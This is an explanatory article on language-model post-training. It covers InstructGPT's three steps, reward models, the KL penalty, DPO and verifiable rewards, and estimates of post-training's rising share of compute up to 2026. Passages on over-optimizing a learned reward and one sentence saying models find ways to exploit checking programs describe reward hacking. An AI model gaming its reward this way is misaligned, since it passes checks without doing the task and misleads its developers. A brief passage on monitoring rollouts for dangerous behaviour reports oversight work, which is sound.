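# Post-training and learning from human feedback: why they take a growing share of AI development and why their results are hard to predict

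## What is post-training, and how does a model learn from human preferences?

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after it has learned to predict text. Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants first pre-train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model. They then post-train the base model to answer questions, follow instructions, turn down some requests and work through hard problems step by step. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between answers and developers turn their choices into a training signal. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT in 2022.

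The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the model imitate example answers. Preference training, which includes RLHF, pushes the model toward answers that people like better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pushes it toward answers that pass a check by a computer program. According to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University (Lambert, 2026), the term "post-training" originated at OpenAI and first became prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

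### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. If a user types "What is the capital of France?", it may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common on the web. Lambert gives an example with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

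Both models contained the fact, but the base model had not learned to treat a prompt as a request. Pre-training would not have taught it to, since a question on a web page may well be followed by more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed the same thing in GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. When given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. When asked about a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. So the model often had the ability to do what users asked, but they could not count on it to do so.

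### Comparisons in place of a written goal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes the ones that lead to a high reward more likely. The reward is a number that measures success, but for many goals nobody can write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons instead. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari video games and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network learned to predict their choices, and the researchers used its output as the reward.

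A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers used comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than they gave scores. Less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment needed human feedback, since the learned reward could be used for the rest.

Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train GPT-3-style models. Readers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing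 longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference scores by about five percentage points.

Stiennon and colleagues attribute the advantage of comparisons over imitation to what imitation leaves out. A model trained to reproduce human text is penalized about as much for an invented fact as for an unexpected synonym, and it learns from careless examples as well as good ones. Comparisons teach the model which of two texts is better, including when those texts contain its own mistakes.

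### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues built the InstructGPT family of models from GPT-3, and their training method became standard. Earlier work had dealt with one task at a time, but this project covered whatever OpenAI's customers typed into its test interface, including requests for stories, lists of ideas, rewrites, summaries and answers. After a screening test, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labelers, through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

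The work began with supervised fine-tuning. Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using the same next-token objective as in pre-training. The training set held 12,725 prompts. The labelers wrote most of these themselves, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their prompts as instructions. After one pass through the data, the model's predictions on unseen examples began to get worse, which is usually the sign to stop. The researchers trained for 16 passes anyway, because further training still raised the ratings that people gave the answers.

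The team then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score. Labelers ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of 33,207 prompts, so each ranking provided between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The team built the reward model from a fine-tuned model by replacing its last layer, which normally produces token probabilities, with one that produces a score. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the largest policy, partly because training one with 175 billion was unstable.

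The last step was reinforcement learning with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The "policy" is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. PPO compares that score with an estimate of the policy's expected score, then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for those that scored worse. It limits the size of each update so that one batch of answers that scored well by chance cannot change the model too much. This step used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human labels.

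Labelers then compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 does better when the prompt begins with text that puts it into an instruction-following mode, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such text. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given the best text the researchers found. In the result that drew the most notice, labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. The post-training took a small fraction of the computation used for pre-training.

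The people who judged the models had also supplied the training data, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of labelers who had produced none of it. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what the source text contains, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT's scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some pre-training text into the PPO step. They also cautioned that the training had fitted the models to the preferences of a particular group, mostly English-speaking contractors who often disagreed with one another and who worked under instructions from OpenAI.

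### From choices to scores

A labeler's choice says only that one answer beat another. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The bridge between the two is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

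P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, a large positive difference gives nearly 1, and a large negative difference gives nearly 0. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

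Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A in 73 cases out of 100. Training then needs a measure of how wrong that prediction was. The usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler actually made:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

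If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all pairs. This widens the gap between the two scores when labelers agree with the model and narrows or reverses it when they disagree.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the labelers' own written answers averaged zero. The size of the difference reflects how often people choose one answer over the other, so if nearly everyone slightly prefers A, the formula gives A a large lead, just as it would if A were far better.

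### The KL penalty and the setting beta

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next move is to train the policy for the highest score it can get. Developers do not do quite that, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from, and a policy that chases the score without limit drifts away from them and can end up worse. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The quantity to maximize is

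expected reward − beta × KL

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Here, it is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the KL is zero. Developers choose beta, a positive number that sets the penalty for each unit of KL. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model saw in training.

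This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert derives it in full. For a given prompt, take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by e^(r/beta), and divide by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

new probability = starting probability × e^(r/beta) / Z

Rearranging the quantity to maximize gives beta × log Z minus beta times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution just described. The policy doesn't affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is that distribution.

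Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The starting model gives the first a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. With beta at 0.5, the multipliers are e^4, about 54.6, and e^2, about 7.4. The products are 10.9 and 5.9, and after rescaling the first answer has a probability of 0.65. A different beta gives a different model:

| Beta | Gain of the first answer relative to the second | New probability of the first answer |
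|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 times | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 times | 0.9998 |

Every row uses the same preference data and the same reward model. With beta at 5, the policy hardly changes. With beta at 0.1, it gives the first answer almost every time, although the scores of 2 and 1 imply that 27 people in 100 would prefer the second. Developers set beta by hand, usually by trial and error, and their choice determines which of these results they get. The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving beta.

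The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer that model would never give stays at zero however high its reward. Real training only approximates the formula's solution, because nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt. PPO works from sampled answers, and developers stop it before the policy reaches the exact solution.

### DPO: the same goal without a separate reward model

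PPO is laborious. It keeps several large networks running at once and has the policy write new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut by reading the solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy:

r = beta × log(new probability / starting probability) + beta × log Z

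Z is a sum over all possible answers, which is infeasible to compute. But it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. In the example with beta at 0.5, the first answer's probability went from 0.2 to 0.65 and the second's from 0.8 to 0.35. Multiplying beta by the log of the new probability over the old gives 0.59 for the first and −0.41 for the second. The difference is 1, which matches the gap between the original scores.

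Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression for the rewards in the reward model's loss and trains the policy on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting model's. The updates are strongest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't generate answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarizing and single-turn dialogue.

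DPO became popular because it is simple, especially with groups that publish their models. It still requires choosing beta and assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes how people choose. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and that gap can widen while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which labelers may never have compared. Lambert offers this as one possible reason why methods that have the policy write new answers during training can still do better than DPO. Another possible reason is that DPO usually learns from answers written by earlier or different models.

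### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can test whether an answer is correct, so the reward doesn't have to come from people's preferences. This is called a verifiable reward. Lambert gives the example of adding up all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final answer in an agreed format. The program extracts the answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution against a set of tests. A Fibonacci function, for instance, must return 55 for the tenth number, and it earns the reward if it passes every test. Lambert and the other researchers who named the method, in the 2024 Tülu 3 project, first considered calling it learning from "ground truth", but many different programs can pass the same tests, and a program can confirm that a solution is correct even if nobody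 has written that solution down.

Training then works much as it does in RLHF, except that the reward comes from a checking program instead of a reward model. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times over the same problems. A reward model estimates what people would prefer from a limited sample of their choices, and it can score any response, including an explanation of an economic concept, where clarity and helpfulness have no agreed measure. A checking program applies a fixed rule and needs no labelers, but it can be used only where someone can write the rule. It also tests only what the rule covers, so an answer of 77 earns the full reward however the model arrived at it. Developers found such rewards less prone to the problems caused by over-optimizing a learned score, so many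 dropped the KL penalty when training models for long step-by-step reasoning.

Most developers now combine all these methods, in recipes that have grown considerably since InstructGPT. Tülu 3 used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, centered on a large run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples came next, followed by a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable rewards with learned ones. In 2026 several developers began to train specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train a final model to reproduce what the specialists had learned. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nine of these specialists, and DeepSeek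 V4 has more than ten.

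## How much of model development is post-training now?

For InstructGPT in 2022, post-training took about 2% as much computation as pre-training. For a coding model that the software company Cursor released in 2026, it took more computation than pre-training. An outside estimate puts post-training at over half of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing capacity by the end of 2026.

These figures measure different things. Figures for single models compare stages of the final training run, which produces the released version. They measure either floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the additions and multiplications that chips carry out, or the chip time those operations take. A company's total compute (computing capacity) also goes to experiments, failed runs, unreleased models and answering customers. Spending also includes costs beyond compute, such as pay for the people who write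 training tasks.

### Single models

Ouyang and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and the PPO step took 60, while pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) Post-training therefore used 1.8% as much compute as pre-training. This small share was typical of the period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI, wrote in a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act.

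Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, raised post-training's share, though slowly at first. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, which was probably o1's base model.

R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1, went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that this training took about 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which is 3.75% of the chip time for pre-training. Epoch AI put the same run at one-fifth of pre-training compute. The two figures use different units, but converting DeepSeek's chip-hours to FLOP should widen the gap, because reinforcement learning usually gets fewer operations out of each chip-hour than pre-training does. DeepSeek's figure is safer because the company had the records of its own chips.

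Some later figures are much higher. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 (December 2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. When xAI announced Grok 4 in July 2025, it described reinforcement learning at "pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Cursor built Composer 1.5, announced in February 2026, on the same pre-trained model as the previous Composer but with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Its post-training used more compute than the model's pre-training.

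| Model | Year | Post-training relative to pre-training | Unit and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) | 2022 | 1.8% | FLOP, from the developer |
| o1 | 2024 | Probably under 10% | FLOP, outside estimate, reasoning training only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | Chip time, from the developer |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | "Pretraining scale" | Developer's description, no number |
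| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Cost, from the developer |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | Compute, from the developer |

A figure of 100% in this table means that post-training was half of the total. The trend is upward, but the models differ too much to justify fitting a curve. Grok 4, for example, came out five months before DeepSeek V3.2 but apparently had a far larger share. xAI and Cursor were launching products, and neither gave a number of operations that others could check. Composer 1.5 specializes in programming, where software tests easily supply rewards, so its ratio may not hold for a general assistant.

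### Whole companies

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, has estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. Lambert showed a chart of these estimates at Cornell, taken from the news site OfficeChai. Pre-training falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The rest, which grows from 28% to 38%, goes to other work such as answering customers. As a share of pre-training and post-training compute alone, post-training rises from 7% to 89%.

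This is an outsider's estimate, and its later quarters are projections. It also merges two companies that may divide their compute quite differently.

The companies may be doing more pre-training even though its share has shrunk. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. If the two companies' combined compute grew at that rate over the two and three-quarter years that SemiAnalysis covers, the total would end up about 20 times as large. Pre-training would have roughly doubled, while post-training would have grown more than 200-fold.

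Anthropic has also released figures, but they divide the total into different categories. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, covers how it allocates compute, among other things. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), Anthropic included the allocation because it shows where a developer is putting its effort and because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to research. Anthropic estimated that in the week of July 13–20, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026). Either kind of work could involve pre-training, post-training or neither,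 so these figures can't be used to check SemiAnalysis's split.

Anthropic's stock-market filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is more useful for setting an upper limit on post-training's share of compute. The company submitted it to the US securities regulator on October 26. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year. Most of it went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

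SemiAnalysis's late-2026 figure of 62% for pre-training and post-training together is compatible with Anthropic's filing, though the filing covers only one of the two companies. The split of that 62% into 7% and 55% has no similar support and rests on one firm's estimate. It may well be right, and the figures for single models are broadly consistent with it.

### Where the compute goes

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute because the model has to produce its own training material. It must write a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, one token at a time before it gets a reward. Pre-training uses text that already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a passage at once.

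Rollouts have become long. Lambert's talk includes measurements by Microsoft AI, which he doesn't count among the frontier developers, of a million rollouts from one day of a production run:

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
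| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A turn here is one step in which the model writes something, such as a command, and gets a result back. Lambert thinks rollouts of an hour or more probably run to millions of tokens, and that the leading companies train on tasks lasting hours to days. If a model makes 16 attempts at one software task and each takes two million tokens, it writes 32 million tokens and receives 16 rewards.

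Duration is an imperfect guide to FLOP, however. A software engineering rollout averages about 22 seconds per turn, and the model may spend part of that time waiting for a program to finish. In competitive programming, the model works for 34 minutes in a single turn and spends nearly all of that time generating text.

Long rollouts also use a lot of memory. To produce each new token, the model uses stored data about the earlier ones. This data, called the KV cache, grows with every token, so a chip can handle fewer long rollouts at once than short ones.

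Running other models adds to the compute used in post-training. When no program can check an answer, developers often have a second language model read the rollout, which is sometimes very long, and score it. Some companies also monitor rollouts for dangerous behavior. Lambert cites OpenAI's estimate, made after a July 2026 security incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it covers. InstructGPT's training included neither language-model judges of this kind nor monitoring. A 6-billion-parameter reward model gave each answer a single score.

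### Experiments and final runs

Experiments account for much of the difference between the figures for single models and those for whole companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. These final runs include both pre-training and post-training.

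OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and final training runs accounted for 9.6% of it. Two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

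The rest of the money went to testing ideas at various scales, generating data and training models that the companies never released. If OpenAI's 2024 pattern still holds, most of what SemiAnalysis counts as post-training must be this kind of work. A company could then use half its compute for post-training, yet use much less to post-train each released model than to pre-train it.

Denain and Wu warn that spending isn't the same as FLOP, because chips almost never reach their peak speed and how close they come depends on the type of work. They assume 15–35% of peak for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. Experiments waste still more time on failed jobs and debugging.

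Suppose a company gives pre-training and reinforcement learning the same number of chip-hours, but the chips run at 30% of peak during pre-training and 10% during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then takes half the chip time but a quarter of the FLOP. If SemiAnalysis's percentages are shares of chip time, the same efficiency gap would put post-training at about 72% of training FLOP in late 2026 instead of 89%, which is still well over half.

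### What counts as post-training?

Several models can share one base model, so a developer can correctly report different figures for post-training's share of compute, depending on how it counts the base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. For example, if a base model used 100 units of compute and three products each used 20 units of post-training, counting the full base model for each product makes post-training 20 units out of 120, or 17%. Counting the base model once for the whole family makes it 60 out of 160, or 38%.

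Text that models generate for training is harder to classify. For Microsoft's phi-4, an example Epoch AI gives, generating synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. The EU's AI Act includes such generation in a model's training compute, while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did not. The same problem arises within post-training. A developer may have a model attempt many problems, keep the good attempts and fine-tune on them, as DeepSeek did for many of R1's 800,000 examples. Generating those attempts involves much the same computation as producing rollouts for reinforcement learning or responding to customers, so a developer could count it as data preparation, training or inference (running a finished model).

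The specialist models of 2026 make post-training's share even harder to measure, because the final model that learns from them may need only a short training run. Epoch AI points out that official counts typically include only the final model's training, not that of the specialists or the training and running of reward models. Kimi K3's post-training would look small by such a count, even though its nine specialists did most of the learning.

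### The 10^26 figure

In December 2026, Anthropic said publicly that most of its recent frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train and that many took considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The statement accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified on X that the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

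In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov quotes McCandlish as referring to "most of the Claude models we released this year". The largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could therefore have taken more.

The figure of 10^26 operations is about 320 times the compute used to pre-train GPT-3, but it is small compared with the computing capacity Anthropic owns or rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that capacity at the end of 2025 as equivalent to more than a million Nvidia H100 chips. Running at a fifth of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a million H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about six days. At a twentieth, which is more realistic for some reinforcement learning, it would take a little over three weeks. Most of the year's compute must therefore have gone to other things, which fits what Denain and Wu found at OpenAI and the Chinese companies.

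Anthropic did not divide the 10^26 between pre-training and post-training, so the bound is compatible with either pre-training or reinforcement learning making up nine-tenths of the training compute.

### Spending on tasks and data

Compute figures leave out the work of the people who write the training tasks. Reinforcement learning on practical work needs environments, which are simulated workplaces with software to use, a task to complete and some way of grading the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. One billion dollars is about 15% of the $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The company's actual spending on environments may have differed from the amount discussed.

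Some of that cost is moving from labor to compute. Epoch AI notes that Moonshot used models to generate whole environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. A company that does this pays fewer people but uses more compute, which may not appear in any count of the model's training compute.

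## Why has post-training grown?

Developers moved compute into post-training mainly because, from about 2024, extra compute improved models' abilities more there than in pre-training. The best evidence is that some models predict text about equally well but differ greatly in what they can do.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over every token in a test text, and a lower loss means better prediction. Developers measure it on the base model, so post-training cannot change it.

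Companies rarely publish their losses. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released figures for the company's base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI code that the company keeps out of training. Two weeks later, Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve. He also compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these pairs:

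| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI apparently built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, so nearly all of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came after pre-training. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 also shows the effect of post-training. GPT-4.5 was slightly better than the other three OpenAI models at predicting the next token of OpenAI's code. Its typical probability for the correct token, computed as e^(−loss), was 41.6%, compared with 40.5% for GPT-4o. Yet it scored 12 points below o3.

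Kaplan cautions that an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one, because each company tests on its own code and in its own units, though the shapes of the two curves can be compared. He also describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A good base model makes a certain level of ability likely, and post-training can add a great deal to it.

The index gains credited to post-training also include the effect of extra compute used when the model answers questions. o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer, so they use far more compute on each question than GPT-4o does. Reinforcement learning trained them to use that compute well, but a single score can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the extra compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Sonnet that could reason at length, and the Sonnets gained seven of their ten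 points with that release.

Seven models from two companies are not many. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same pattern in 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, adjusted it for differences in how models split text into tokens, and fitted a straight-line formula:

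index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The term c, the yearly gain among models with equally good base models, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. Post-training is the obvious candidate, but c also includes the effects of anything else that changed over those 18 months, such as how long models reason before answering. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' closed models.

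The timing also roughly fits. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in April 2024, when the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster. That is some months before OpenAI released o1, but scores are noisy and it is hard to date a change in trend exactly. On a second measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, progress sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) later split the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with research, but nobody had offered that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for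 reasoning explains both speed-ups and reached Anthropic later. This explanation rests on few data points, and it doesn't rule out help from agents in Anthropic's case.

### A small base made growth cheap

Before September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models received about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. A developer in that position can multiply post-training by ten and hardly notice the bill. Suppose pre-training costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, the round numbers that Epoch AI uses to illustrate the point:

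| Post-training | Total with $200 million of pre-training | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $202 million | |
| $20 million | $220 million | 9% |
| $200 million | $400 million | 82% |
| $2 billion | $2.2 billion | 450% |

The first tenfold increase adds little to the budget, the second nearly doubles it, and the third makes post-training the main expense. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were able to increase this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that pace, all three increases in the table would take a year, and Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the growth could not last much longer than a year.

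Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training compute with the new reasoning methods was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, which would have cost about a hundred times more. It also estimated that the methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In the example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training would match the performance of the original $202 million model. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten rough because it rests on limited data and varies from one test to another.

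GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. It could in principle have post-trained GPT-4.5 in the same way, but Epoch AI offers several reasons why it didn't. A larger model needs more compute to generate rollouts and to run the many experiments that precede a big run. Good training tasks were scarce. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models had been outperforming its own at coding and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

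Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on research compute to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, even though the final training run was smaller. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered to OpenAI, which could have trained a small model to copy a large one.

### Rewards that hold up, and work that the web doesn't show

In 2022, developers kept RLHF runs short because a policy can get worse if it trains too long against a reward model, so cheap compute would have helped little. Programs that check answers stay reliable for longer, although models do find ways to exploit them, so training can run much longer and still improve the model. Mathematics and programming supplied many tasks that programs could check, and reasoning models first outperformed other models in these subjects.

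Customers also wanted agents, which are systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The web is a poor source of training data for this because it holds plenty of finished code but few records of someone running a test, reading the error, trying a fix and repeating the process many times. Even a perfect record would contain someone else's mistakes, and an agent has to recover from its own. Reinforcement learning in a simulated workplace lets an agent make mistakes and practice recovering from them, but it requires the long rollouts that take up so much chip time.

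Companies also want models to decline certain requests, keep to a format, admit uncertainty or adopt a certain tone. A larger base model will not do these things merely because it predicts text better. Kaplan lists being "helpful, honest, and harmless" among the things that reinforcement learning teaches, along with writing code and solving science problems. Raschka says that pre-training gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. This division is a little too neat for long reinforcement learning runs, which seem to build skills as well as uncover them, but it explains why developers need both stages.

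### From three steps to many specialists

Post-training gained more steps as its aims multiplied. InstructGPT was trained in three steps, each done once. Two years later, Tülu 3 was trained on about 74 times as many fine-tuning examples, with an added stage that used verifiable rewards. DeepSeek then shifted the emphasis to reinforcement learning with R1.

In 2026, developers of specialist models take this further. They train each model for one area, such as mathematics, programming or web research, and then merge the models by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). At each point in a text, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. In one variant, the student writes the text and the teacher for that area assesses each token, so training corrects the student's own mistakes.

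Training specialists separately has practical advantages. A single run that mixes every kind of task has to balance rewards on different scales and wait for coding rollouts that last 90 minutes while instruction-following ones finish in two. With separate runs, teams can work in parallel and improve the coding specialist without repeating the mathematics training. But separate runs also add to post-training compute, because nine specialists need nine rounds of reinforcement learning before merging begins, while a single pre-training run can serve all of them.

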